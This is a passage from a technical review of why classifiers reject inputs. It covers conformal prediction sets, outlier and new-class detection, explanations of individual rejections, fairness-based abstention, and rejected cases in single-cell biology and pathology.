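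The guarantee also no longer holds when the data distribution changes. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that prediction sets with a 90% coverage target missed it on nearly all of the altered ImageNet test sets. The prediction sets grew larger, which gave some warning of the lost coverage. But *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) found that without its proposed correction, set sizes barely varied, regardless of how far coverage had fallen.

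### How the score changes the meaning of an empty set

The guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, but the score determines which inputs get empty sets. For the classifier that uses only weight, with huskies centred on 22 kg and Labradors on 30 kg, one possible score is 1 minus the class probability. Another is high where the density of the class is low. The table gives the p-values for husky and Labrador, calculated with many held-out dogs, and the sets at α = 0.04.

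| Weight | Probability score: p-values | Set | Density score: p-values | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 kg | 0.50 and below 0.001 | Husky | 1.00 and below 0.001 | Husky |
| 26 kg | 0.023 and 0.023 | Empty | 0.046 and 0.046 | Both |
| 42 kg | below 0.001 and above 0.999 | Labrador | below 0.001 and below 0.001 | Empty |

With the density score, the ambiguous dog correctly gets both labels and the outlier gets an empty set. With the probability score, the ambiguous dog gets an empty set, because it has a probability of 0.5 for each breed and few dogs of either breed have so low a probability for their own. The outlier, which weighs 42 kg, gets the single label "Labrador" because its probability for that breed is higher than almost any real Labrador's.

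In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) say that sets built on class probabilities have an inherent weakness, because the inputs most likely to get an empty set are those for which all classes are equally probable. If all classes share one threshold, an empty set means only that the largest probability is too low, as in Chow's rule. With two classes, such a system can produce empty sets or two-label sets at a given α, but never both, so it can't use them to indicate two different reasons for rejection.

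The meaning of low credibility also depends on the nonconformity score. In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022) reject inputs with low credibility, using a nonconformity score that compares class probabilities. With this score, the best label conforms least when two classes tie, so low credibility points to ambiguity.

Even with a density score, the prediction set indicates the right reason for a rejection only if α is suitable. At α = 0.1, the 26 kg dog would also get an empty set, because it is among the least typical 10% of each breed.

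### Density-based sets on photographs

Hechtlinger and colleagues applied the density score to ImageNet. They took 2,048 features per picture from a trained network and estimated a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes. Because the densities are separate, developers can add or remove a class without retraining the others.

All 100 images of random noise got empty sets at α = 0.01, and all 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock got empty sets at α = 0.5. An ordinary classifier gave 7 of the paintings a probability above 0.5 for a class such as "ant" or "poncho". A photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston got an empty set at α = 0.55. ImageNet has no boxing class, and the ordinary classifier's top prediction was "volleyball".

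The noise result is stronger because at α = 0.01 few ordinary pictures can get an empty set. At α = 0.5, 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures got one, even though the sets averaged 2.7 labels per picture. An empty set for a single painting is therefore weak evidence, though 11 ordinary pictures would be very unlikely to all get empty sets. At α = 0.7, the pictures without a label included a grey whale, a bakery and a garter snake, all ImageNet classes.

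In a two-class test on celebrity portraits, the share of empty sets was roughly equal to α, and nearly all errors were empty sets. This helps avoid wrong labels, but every increase in α means that more ordinary faces are treated as fitting no known class.

Deliberate attacks can also produce empty sets. Hechtlinger and colleagues altered 200 correctly classified pictures to force a particular wrong label. For one type of attack at α = 0.5, the set never contained the true label and contained the attacker's label in 1.5% of cases. Most of the sets were empty, even though the pictures still showed objects of known classes.

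### Using unlabelled inputs to find outliers

Density sets are built from each class separately, so they can include a label that a comparison between classes would rule out. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, simulated two classes that differ clearly in one of ten features and barely overlap. Many inputs still got both labels, because the density score gives the nine irrelevant features as much influence as the useful one.

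Their method, BCOPS, uses the unlabelled inputs that the system has to label. For each known class, it trains a classifier to tell that class's training examples from the unlabelled inputs, and uses the output to estimate

fit to class k = density of class k / (density of class k + density of the new inputs)

An input gets an empty set if its kind is much more common among the new inputs than in any known class. The conformal comparison then adds the usual guarantee for each known class. In the simulation, a third of the new inputs were outliers that differed from both classes in a second feature. With α = 0.05, the results were:

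| Basis of the sets | Outliers with an empty set | Known-class inputs with only the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Class density | 46% | 57% |
| Class probability | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

In a test on handwritten digits where the known classes were 0 to 5, BCOPS was also the best of the three methods at withholding labels from the digits 6 to 9, but it did slightly worse than class probabilities on the known digits.

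BCOPS had its best result on network traffic. Guan and Tibshirani trained it on normal connections and two kinds of attack, then tested it on those plus other kinds of attack. An ordinary classifier labelled more than half of the new attacks "normal". BCOPS gave 97.3% of them an empty set and still labelled 99.94% of the known-class connections correctly. Because α was only 0.0005, only about 140 known-class connections got empty sets, compared with about 8,600 new attacks. In this test, 98% of the connections with empty sets were new attacks.

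Guan and Tibshirani also show how to estimate the detection rate without labelled outliers. Suppose 1,000 dogs arrive, 120 get empty sets, and the system estimates that 900 are of known breeds. If held-out dogs get empty sets 4% of the time, about 36 of the 120 are of known breeds and the other 84 are outliers. The detection rate is then about 84 out of 100, and about 70% of the empty sets come from outliers. This second figure is the one needed to label the reason for a rejection. Estimating the 900 requires some inputs that no outlier resembles, as Narasimhan and colleagues' method does.

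BCOPS assumes that each known class looks the same as in training and that only the class proportions may change. It treats anything else as an outlier, including a dachshund in snow if the training images had none. It also needs a batch of new inputs, so it can't judge the first malamute as soon as it arrives.

### A label for classes not yet seen

Xie and colleagues treat new classes separately from outliers. They assume all inputs come from one source with many possible labels, some not yet seen. Ordinary prediction sets can't contain those unseen labels, so coverage can't exceed the share of inputs with labels already seen. In one of their examples, half of the next inputs have unseen labels, so coverage is at most 50% instead of the intended 90%.

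Their method can add a "joker" to the set, which stands for every label not yet seen. It is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of classes seen exactly once to predict how often a new one will appear. The p-value for "new class" is

(1 + number of classes seen exactly once) / (1 + number of labelled examples)

Suppose a dog shelter has labelled 999 dogs, and 49 breeds appeared only once. The p-value is 50/1,000, or 0.05. The system can refine this by counting only the dogs among those 49 that look at least as much like the common breeds as the new dog does. If 5 of them do, the p-value drops to 6/1,000, or 0.006.

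The system leaves out the joker if the p-value is no higher than a fixed share of α, such as 0.02. The new dog's set would then contain only known breeds. A dog that looks less familiar than all 49 keeps the p-value of 0.05, so its set includes the joker alongside any plausible known breeds. The joker therefore means that the evidence against a new class was too weak to rule one out, not that there was evidence for one.

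A set with only the joker is a stronger claim because it requires a second test that rejects all known classes together. In the experiments, however, this test used only label counts and a random draw, not the input's features, so a lone joker couldn't show why that input was unusual.

On artificial data and photographs of celebrities, the method kept its coverage at the target, while the coverage of ordinary prediction sets fell below the target when new labels were common. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be too cautious because it divides α among three tests.

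The joker wouldn't help the original breed classifier. Its developers collected many pictures of each of four chosen breeds, so no breed appears only once and the p-value for "new class" is close to zero. The counts are evidence about unseen breeds only if the labelled dogs were sampled in the same way as future dogs will be.

### Set size as a reason label

An empty set can indicate that an input is novel if the score measures how well the input fits each class separately and α is low enough that few known-class inputs get empty sets. Even then, it means only that the input is unlike the examples of every known class, and it doesn't separate outliers from new classes. Some systems put a label into every empty set, which removes this signal. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses that convention in one of its proofs.

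The evidence that two-label sets reflect ambiguity is stronger for averages over many inputs than for single inputs. *Tilted Mondrian* proves that the average set can't fall below a certain size if labels are hard to predict. But *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) cites a study by Hagos and Lundström that found only a weak or very weak correlation between set size and ambiguity in human labels. One possible cause is that the held-out examples record only the majority vote. If six of ten people call a dog a Labrador, it then counts as a clear Labrador. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) shows that calibrating on such votes makes the sets too small.

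Set size can also change with the score used to build the set, even when the input and the classifier stay the same. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a score that often cuts the share of sets without exactly one label substantially, for example by 20%. Keeping the p-values preserves more information than keeping only the set. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau and Zargarbashi (2026) found that measures built from all the p-values often rank inputs better for rejecting likely errors and detecting changed conditions.

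*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tested prediction-set size on the light spectra of exploding stars and other changing objects in the sky. The classifier was trained on seven classes, and the test included 289 spectra of 11 other types. The nonconformity score was 1 minus the class probability. At α = 0.1, 89% of the spectra from the seven classes got a single label, but so did 77.5% of the 289. About 40% of the 289 were rare members of families that the seven classes cover, such as novae, so some of their single labels were arguably right.

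At α = 0.2, 40% of the 289 spectra got empty prediction sets. Because the score is built on class probabilities, an empty set shows only that no class was probable enough to include, and up to about 20% of spectra from known classes could get one too. The paper therefore overstates this result when it calls it a strong sign that no known class fits.

The astronomers therefore added a separate anomaly score that combines 16 measures, including distances and densities. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 82% of the 289 spectra when the classifier had extra training on other rare spectra, and 34% without that training. Their final rule uses the anomaly score and the classifier's confidence instead of set size. It raises an alert if the anomaly score is high, sends the spectrum to a person if the score is not high but confidence is low, and otherwise gives a label. Of the tenth of known-class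 spectra with the lowest confidence, 72% had an anomaly score too low for an alert, so the rule would send them to a person as uncertain cases.

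## Explaining a single rejection

The astronomers' rule sends uncertain spectra to a person, who has to work out why each one is uncertain. An explanation of the rejection can help by pointing to particular measurements or parts of a picture. The most practical kind shows what would have to change for the system to accept the input.

### The smallest change that lifts a rejection

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would have changed the system's decision. Artelt and colleagues, who applied the idea to rejections by prototype classifiers, look for the new input x′ with the lowest

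total change = |x′_1 − x_1| + ... + |x′_d − x_d|

among all inputs whose certainty score reaches the threshold. Each term is the change in one of the d features. Minimising this sum tends to leave many features as they were, and Artelt and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer simple explanations.

For each prototype, the method finds the smallest change to the input that would make the system accept it with that prototype's label, then keeps the smallest of these changes. The table shows the results for the in-between dog and the distant dog, which have the same relative similarity. The threshold is 0.5, and the prototypes are again at (−1, 0) for huskies and (1, 0) for Labradors.

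| | In-between dog | Distant dog |
|---|---|---|
| Position | (−0.05, 0.31) | (−5, 9.17) |
| Relative similarity | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Nearest accepted position | (−0.30, 0.31) | (−3.22, 1.22) |
| Total change | 0.25 | 9.7 |

The in-between dog needs a small shift in one measurement, away from the Labradors, while the distant dog needs large changes in both. The counterfactual therefore contains information missing from the score.

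The size of the change is still an unreliable sign of the kind of rejection. A dog at (−3.8, 0) lies beyond the huskies but so close to the accepted range that a change of 0.07 is enough for the system to accept it. The direction of the change is a better clue, because this dog has to move towards the boundary between the breeds, while the in-between dog has to move away from it. This is easy to see on a sketch with two measurements but much harder with 30.

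*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the distance to a counterfactual as an outlier score, so the same computation detects the outlier and provides an explanation.

### Recovering a known cause

Artelt and colleagues tested their explanations by creating rejections with a known cause. They used measurements of wines, breast tumours, patients with possible liver fibrosis, and pregnancies screened for chromosomal abnormalities. They added random noise to 30% of the features in the test data, then selected the inputs that the system had accepted before the noise and rejected after it. Recall is the share of the noisy features that appear in the explanation. The numbers of changed features come from a separate test.

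| Data set (features) | Relative similarity: features changed | Recall | Boundary distance: features changed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 5.7 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
| Breast tumours (30) | 12.7 | 0.99 | 4.2 | 0.45 |
| Pregnancies (18) | 4.4 | 0.98 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| Liver fibrosis (12) | 4.1 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 0.62 |

Explanations that change more features tend to have higher recall. The simplest method tested used the nearest accepted training example as the counterfactual. It had a recall of 1.00 throughout, but on three of the four data sets it changed every feature, which explains nothing. Explanations for a threshold on class probabilities had a recall of 0.75 to 1.00 and changed between 70% and 97% of the features. The result for relative similarity is more impressive because those explanations changed less than half of the features.

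Artelt and colleagues think the missed features are most likely due to the search for the sparsest explanation, the one with the fewest changes. The smallest change that raises a score enough may not reverse what lowered it. Suppose a dog's score, its distance from the boundary, rises by 2 for each unit of leg length and by 1 for each unit of weight. A faulty scale has recorded the weight 1 unit too low, which leaves the score 1 point below the threshold. Correcting the weight takes a change of 1 unit, but adding half a unit of leg length has the same effect. The counterfactual therefore lists leg length, which was measured correctly, and it would do so whatever had lowered the score.

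Relative similarity is less prone to this mistake because it also falls as an input moves away from both prototypes. In the two-prototype example, the system rejects every dog whose second measurement is above 1.73, whatever its first measurement. If noise pushes the second measurement far above 1.73, the explanation has to include that measurement.

### Explanations for any classifier

These methods rely on the formulas of prototype classifiers. In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022), Artelt and colleagues describe a version that needs only the system's decisions:

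1. Generate many inputs close to the rejected one.
2. Record which of them the system rejects.
3. Fit a small decision tree that imitates these decisions.
4. Compute a counterfactual for the tree, or list the features that matter most in it.

Artelt and colleagues repeated the noise test with three types of classifier, each of which rejected inputs with low credibility. Recall was much lower than for relative similarity, at 0.04 to 0.50 for counterfactuals and 0.18 to 0.58 for the lists of important features. They say this was because the explanations were very short, with counterfactuals usually changing about one feature, and because the trees seemed too insensitive to the noise.

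A tree can also reproduce the decision without showing its cause. In the noise test with a random forest on the tumour data, the surrogate trees agreed with every rejection, but the counterfactuals identified only 16% of the noisy features and the lists only 18%.

Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2023), in *I do not know! but why?*, extended this approach to other explanations by example. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, describe the result as a framework that includes counterfactual and "even if" explanations.

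### "Even if" explanations

An "even if" explanation, or semifactual, describes a change that would have left the rejection in place. For example, the system would still have rejected a dog even if its legs had been 5 cm longer. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, compute several of these for each rejection. Each one should meet four conditions:

- The system still rejects the changed input, with a certainty no lower than before.
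- The change is large.
- It affects few features.
- It uses different features from the previous explanations.

The condition on certainty rules out a useless answer, in which a strange dog stays rejected because the change makes it even stranger.

Artelt and Hammer ran the noise test again and computed three explanations per rejection, each of which changed about one feature. In eight of the 12 combinations of classifier and data set, at least 89% of the explanations were valid, but with one classifier on the fibrosis data only 40% were. Recall of the noisy features was between 0.08 and 0.21. Low recall is better here because an "even if" explanation should list features that didn't cause the rejection.

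However, the low recall is weak evidence of success. With 13 features, picking one at random recovers 8% of the noisy features on average, and picking three recovers 23%. Random explanations would therefore have scored about as well.

Artelt and Hammer write that such explanations can be used to save people effort by showing which changes wouldn't help, or to wrongly convince them that nothing would. Adding a counterfactual reduces that risk.

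### Features without a reason

Both kinds of explanation list features but don't identify the kind of rejection. The classifier that rejected a 42 kg dog for low density accepts dogs of up to 34.3 kg, so the counterfactual is a dog of 34.3 kg. This counterfactual is the same whether the scale is faulty or the dog is a Bernese mountain dog.

Following the explanation can do harm when the input belongs to a new class. If the Bernese mountain dog lost 7.7 kg, the system would accept it and label it "Labrador". The counterfactual shows how to get a label, but the system has no correct label for this dog.

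Another difficulty is that the smallest change that would get a rejected photograph accepted may be invisible to people, as with attacks such as DeepFool. Artelt and Hammer acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure realistic examples, and the counterfactual method doesn't either.

### Explaining outlier detectors with concepts

For photographs, *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) explains a detector's decisions using concepts such as "furry dog skin" instead of pixels. A concept is a direction in the network's internal features, and a picture's concept score measures how closely its best-matching patch follows that direction. The method learns the concepts without labels for them. It aims for concept scores that contain enough information to reproduce the detector's behaviour and that differ clearly between accepted and rejected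 pictures.

They measure the first aim by rebuilding the network's features from the concept scores alone and running the detector on the result:

detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the rebuilt features give 0.78, completeness is (0.78 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5), or 0.70. A completeness of 1 means the concepts account for all of the detector's ability to separate the groups.

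Choi and colleagues tested five detectors, including energy and Mahalanobis scores, on a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, using pictures of places as outliers. Concepts learned with an older method explained the classifier's labels almost completely, but scored only 0.67 to 0.77 on detection completeness, a measure of how fully concepts explain a detector's decisions. Concepts learned with Choi and colleagues' method scored 0.94 to 0.97. An explanation of why a network labels a picture "collie" may therefore omit much of what makes a detector reject that picture.

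To explain one rejection, the method compares the picture's concept scores with the average scores of accepted pictures that have the same predicted label. For pictures labelled "dolphin", two of the most important concepts were dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea, and a rejected picture with that label might lack both.

In one example, the classifier labelled a horse "collie" and the detector rejected the picture. The picture's concept scores didn't match the collie average, which explains the rejection. They didn't match the horse average either, because accepted horses typically had a round brown body and a brown oval face. Choi and colleagues suggest adding more varied horses to the training data, such as black and white ones.

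This is close to a real reason label, "unusual member of a known class". But someone had to know the animal was a horse to make the second comparison. An animal from a new class would also fail to match the collie average, and there would be no correct average to try next.

The method can also help explain why an outlier was missed. One picture from the set of places passed as a collie because it scored high on "furry dog skin", and it did show such fur. A practical drawback is that learning the concepts requires a separate collection of outliers, which developers may not have.

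*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) obtains concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each input with only a few active units. The paper used a model that handles images and text to judge whether the most active concepts matched what was visible in each picture. They matched known-class pictures better than outliers, and the gap was larger in the network's later layers. The concepts listed for an outlier are therefore often a poor description of the picture and could mislead a reader who takes them literally.

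The size of an explanation can also help identify outliers. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) computes sets of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantee that small changes to the other pixels won't change a classifier's label. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the size of this set separated digits from traffic signs and other photographs better than softmax confidence did.

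### Unfairness as a further reason

A classifier can also reject an input because the label might be unfair to the person it describes. IFAC, built by Lenders and colleagues, does this. They tested it on predictions of income and of whether criminal defendants would reoffend.

IFAC first looks for groups that receive an unfavourable label unusually often. For example, a classifier might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with the same degree. IFAC then individually checks each new person who belongs to such a group. In the experiments, it compared the ten white men in the training data most similar to that person with the ten most similar people from other groups. It treated a low-income prediction as unfair if the share with a high income was more than 30 percentage points higher among the white men.

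The system combines this result with the classifier's confidence, using a separate threshold for each row:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the fairness checks** | Gives the label | Rejects for uncertainty |
| **Fails the fairness checks** | Rejects for unfairness | Gives the opposite label |

The system tests fairness separately, so each rejection has a recorded reason. However, when a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses the label instead of passing the case to a person, on the assumption that the label was probably wrong. It also reverses the label when it has used up its allowed number of unfairness rejections.

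Lenders and colleagues compared IFAC with a rejector based only on confidence, with both set to label about 80% of people. On the income data with a random forest, accuracy was 78% without rejection, 83% with the confidence rejector and 80% with IFAC. They also measured how often the classifier wrongly labelled each group's high earners as low-income. The confidence rejector mostly helped the group that was already better off. With it, the largest gap between groups was 40 percentage points, between white men and Black women, which was wider than without any rejection. IFAC reduced the largest gap to 20 points.

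Two of its explanations show why a person still has to judge the reason. In both, the classifier had labelled Black women in their thirties who work in management as "low income", although most similar white men earned a high income. In one case, many of those men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the label. In the other, the men had the same education and hours, so a reviewer might overrule it. A recorded reason of "unfairness" therefore means that the prediction failed a statistical comparison, which a person can question by looking at its details.

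### Does the rejector have to learn when to reject?

Schuster argues that a system's design determines whether its rejections can be explained at all. The relevant design choice is whether abstention is "merged", meaning the classifier learns it in training, or "attached", typically as a threshold on the classifier's confidence.

The argument starts from the requirement that an explanation refer to the input features that led to the output. A merged system learns to link certain features to "reject", just as it links others to "husky". Any method that explains the label "husky" can therefore explain "reject" too. An attached threshold has no such link, so the only direct explanation for a rejection is that confidence was too low. Schuster also allows an indirect explanation, in which a person combines the reasons for two labels, for example that the head looks like a husky's and the tail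 like a retriever's.

Schuster applies this only to ambiguity and calls explanations of outliers "rather trivial", since one can always point to the distance from the training data. That distance is enough to explain why an input is an outlier, but Choi and colleagues' horse example shows that more specific explanations are possible and that developers can use them to decide which pictures to add.

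#### The smudge and the monkeys

Schuster's main evidence comes from Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*. Their deep abstaining classifier has an extra output for "reject", with probability r, but no training picture carries that label. It learns when to reject from its training loss:

loss = (1 − r) × classification loss + a × log[1 / (1 − r)]

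The classification loss uses the class probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 without r. The number a sets the penalty for rejecting. While r is still close to 0, training raises it for a picture if −log(probability of the given label) exceeds a. With a = 1, this happens when that probability is below 0.37.

In one experiment, researchers put a smudge on 10% of the training pictures and gave those pictures random labels. On new pictures, the classifier rejected most of the smudged ones and almost nothing else. For one rejected picture, a heat map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced an output, showed the smudge as the cause. When the researchers removed the smudge from that picture, the classifier labelled it correctly and the heat map highlighted the object.

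In another experiment, all the monkeys in the training data had random labels. The classifier rejected about 80% of new monkeys, and the heat map highlighted the monkey's features. An ordinary classifier often mislabeled monkeys with confidence above 0.9, so a confidence threshold would have accepted many of those mistakes.

These results support Schuster's claim that a network can learn a link between features and rejection without any examples labelled "reject". But the link exists only for problems present in training, and it can disappear. With longer training at a low learning rate, the network memorised the random labels and stopped rejecting those pictures, so Thulasidasan and colleagues used a separate set of pictures to decide when to stop training.

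The heat maps also don't show the reason for a rejection. A highlighted monkey could equally explain the label "monkey", and nothing in the picture shows that the training labels were random. The researchers could interpret the map because they had randomized those labels themselves.

#### Counterfactuals for attached thresholds

Rejections by attached thresholds can sometimes be explained from input features, so the claim that they can't be is too strong. All the rejectors in Artelt and colleagues' noise tests were attached thresholds, and for relative similarity, the counterfactuals identified nearly all the noisy features. This is possible because the score depends on the input, so one can calculate which feature changes would raise it, even if the system never learned what a rejected input looks like. Schuster cites this work as a first approach to explaining rejections and lists "what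 would have to change" among the accepted forms of explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about thresholds.

The weaker claim that the quality of an explanation for an attached threshold depends on the score holds up better. Recall was lower for boundary distance, and the version for any classifier did worse still. A merged system might do better on such rejections, but the smudge and monkey experiments don't establish this because they show heat maps for only a few pictures, each with one obvious planted cause, and give no recall figure to compare.

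### Usefulness to people

Artelt and colleagues evaluated their counterfactuals only with computed measures such as recall. They said a user study was needed to test whether the explanations help people, and Artelt and Hammer said the same of "even if" explanations. Lenders and colleagues also left user studies to future work. They suggested explaining accepted cases too, so that people can examine the classifier's other decisions.

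Psychologists have studied how people understand "if only" and "even if" statements outside machine learning. *Even if Explanations* (2023) describes experiments with a story about Philip, who has an allergic reaction after choosing an ice-cream sundae. "If only" statements led people to think of other desserts that would have prevented the reaction, while "even if" statements led them to think of desserts that would not have. This fits the intended use of counterfactuals to point out changes that would help, and of "even if" explanations to point out changes that wouldn't. The experiments don't show that either kind of explanation would help a doctor handle a rejected scan.

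Choi and colleagues call a study with people the ultimate test of an explanation, but they did not run one. They expect such a study to be harder for outlier detectors than for ordinary classifiers. With a classifier, people can guess which features should matter for a label such as "dolphin" and compare their guess with the explanation. To judge whether a detector was right to reject a picture, people would need a sense of the whole range of normal pictures, which a few examples may not give them.

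## Rejected cases in biology, medicine and human review

Biologists who use classifiers to label cells have to deal with thousands of rejections. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active thousands of genes are in each cell. A classifier compares these measurements with a labelled reference collection to identify the cell's type, such as a T cell or a B cell, which are both immune cells. Many classifiers return "unassigned" if no label is probable enough.

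An unassigned cell may be damaged and have lost much of its RNA, be partway between two types, or belong to a type nobody has described. Two cells that stuck together during the experiment can also look like a single intermediate cell. A biologist would discard the damaged cell and the stuck pair but would want to study the others.

### Cells from the wrong tissue

Abdelaal, Michielsen and colleagues (2019) tested 22 classifiers on 27 data sets in *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. One of the classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) that rejects cells with a low class probability, is still a common baseline for newer methods, including the labelling method *MethyAnno*.

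In one test, the researchers trained classifiers on one tissue and gave them cells from another, so the right response was to reject every cell. Two classifiers, scmapcluster and scPred, rejected close to 100% in all four versions. The SVM and scmapcell were also among the better classifiers, but both failed when trained on mouse pancreas and tested on mouse brain. They labelled every brain cell they didn't reject as a "beta cell", the pancreatic cell that makes insulin.

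In a second test, Abdelaal and colleagues removed some cell types from the training data. When the training data contained no T cells, the SVM labelled almost all T cells "B cell", although the researchers had expected them to be easy to reject because they differ clearly from the other cells. When only the CD4+ T cells were missing, the SVM correctly rejected 75.57% of them. The training data still contained two types of CD8+ cells, the other main group of T cells, and the CD4+ cells resembled both about equally, so neither type had a high probability. After the researchers also removed one of the CD8+ types, the SVM rejected only 10.53% of the CD4+ cells.

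The SVM had therefore rejected cells of a new class because of ambiguity. A reason label based on its probabilities would have placed the cells "between two types of CD8+ cell", although they belonged to neither. Whether the SVM rejected the new type depended on how many similar types were among its known classes.

A classifier can reject most of the cells in a sample that contains no new types. An SVM rejected 61.8% of 65,943 blood cells, although all of them belonged to 11 known types, six of which were closely related T cells. Rejection increased with finer labels, from 1.1% when a set of mouse brain cells was divided into 16 types to 19.8% when it was divided into 92. It decreased with more data, from 28.9% with 463 cells from a large mouse collection to 1.3% with all 45,469.

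scPred scored almost perfectly on the wrong-tissue test, but after training on mouse brain cells, it rejected every human brain cell. The task was only to sort cells into three broad types that both species have, and almost all the other classifiers did this well. The human measurements came from cell nuclei and the mouse ones from whole cells, so the difference in species, laboratory method or both may have caused the rejections.

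### Stopping at a broader label

Cell types form a hierarchy, which makes a compromise between a precise label and no label possible. Theunissen, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware single-cell annotation with a hierarchical reject option*, studied systems that return the most specific label they can support. Suppose a classifier gives a blood cell these probabilities:

- memory CD4+ T cell: 0.45
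- naive CD4+ T cell: 0.35
- CD8+ T cell: 0.15
- B cell: 0.05

With a threshold of 0.7, an ordinary rejector returns "unknown". A hierarchical one adds up the probabilities within each broader group:

CD4+ T cell: 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80

T cell: 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95

It therefore returns "CD4+ T cell". With a threshold of 0.9, it would return "T cell". It returns "unknown" only if no group below the top of the hierarchy reaches the threshold.

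This version works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Another version trains a separate classifier for each branching point and multiplies the probabilities along the path to the label. For the same cell, the probabilities might be 0.95 for "T cell", 0.84 for "CD4+" among T cells and 0.56 for "memory" among CD4+ cells, and their product is again about 0.45.

Theunissen and colleagues compared the approaches on five data sets from mice, humans and fruit flies, using three kinds of classifier. At the same threshold, hierarchical rejection labelled substantially fewer cells "unknown" than ordinary rejection did. The benefit depended on the classifier. Random forests and SVMs returned many intermediate labels, but logistic regression returned very few, because most of its probabilities were high. The researchers therefore recommend plotting accuracy and rejection rate for each new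 use before choosing a threshold.

They also argue that logistic regression wasn't overconfident, because its accuracy was between 80% and 90%. That doesn't follow, because its average confidence could have been even higher. Their accuracy measure also counts a correct broad label as a success, and "T cell" is much easier to get right than "memory CD4+ T cell".

The study didn't test new cell types, and the researchers had removed pairs of cells stuck together and cells of unknown type from the data. They consider their confidence scores poorly suited to finding new types. A hierarchical rejector could mislabel a cell of a new type, such as one of the missing CD4+ cells. If that cell gets probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 for the two CD8+ types, an ordinary rejector with a threshold of 0.7 rejects it, but a hierarchical one adds the two and returns "CD8+ T cell". The label would be right if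 the hierarchy had no CD8+ group and went straight to "T cell".

Later methods handle new cell types in different ways. *CeLLTra* treats a cell as a new type if its probability is spread widely over the known types, so a cell between two known types could also count as new. *scHeteroNet* computes an energy score for novelty separately from the label, then shares this score among neighbouring cells in a network of similar cells. *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* returns prediction sets, but states that types absent from the reference data break the coverage guarantee. Even when a "novel" result is correct, a biologist still has to work out what the cell is, since such cells are often rare subtypes, transitional states or distinct discoveries, according to *MethyAnno*.

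### Rejected medical samples

*An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* (Neto, Montezuma and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that sorts microscope slides of bowel tissue into three classes: no abnormal growth, low-grade lesions, and high-grade lesions, which include cancer. The classifier labelled 93.44% of 900 test slides correctly. Rejecting the least confident 4% raised accuracy on the rest to about 95%, rejecting 16% raised it to 97.27%, and rejecting 50% raised it to 99.48%.

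These percentages imply that 59 of the 900 labels were wrong without rejection, and that rejecting 16% removed 144 slides and left about 21 errors among the other 756. The rejected slides therefore included about 38 wrong labels and 106 correct ones. Their error rate was about 26%, nearly ten times that of the accepted slides, so low confidence was a useful warning.

But a curve of accuracy against rejection rate is only another way to plot selective risk against coverage, so it would look the same whatever caused those 38 errors. The tissue might be on the border between low and high grade, the scan might be poor, or the reference label might be wrong.

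Some of the reference labels in this test were wrong. The classifier originally disagreed with the label on 81 slides, and pathologists who reviewed those slides blind found that it was right about 22. Correcting those labels raised its accuracy from 91% to 93.44%. Because the pathologists reviewed only the disagreements, their corrections could raise the accuracy but not lower it.

A new disease could not have caused any of the rejections, because one of the three labels was correct for every test slide. Neto and colleagues had left out slides from patients with known or suspected inflammatory bowel disease, as well as infections, serrated lesions and other types of polyp. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the system would reject a serrated lesion or confidently give it one of the three labels. The researchers plan to add serrated lesions in future work.

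#### Diseases missing from training

Researchers can test whether a classifier rejects new diseases by leaving some known ones out of training. *Building gene expression profile classifiers with a simple and efficient rejection option in R* (Benso, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2011) did this with gene expression measurements from 196 samples of seven blood cancers. The classifiers learned three to six of the diseases, and half of the test samples came from the others. The best classifier, a random forest, accepted between 61% and 77% of the samples from known diseases and rejected between 63% and 78% of those from unseen ones. These results are modest, and the data set is small and old.

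Benso and colleagues' system already had two kinds of rejection. It returned "rejected" if even the most probable disease had a low probability, and "uncertain" if two diseases had similar, middling probabilities. With a lower limit of 0.3, an upper limit of 0.7 and a minimum gap of 0.2, a sample with top two probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 would be "uncertain", and one with 0.25 and 0.20 would be "rejected". An unseen disease that resembled two known ones equally could still be labelled "uncertain", like the CD4+ cells. The published results measure only acceptance and rejection, so they don't show how often either output matched the actual reason for rejection.

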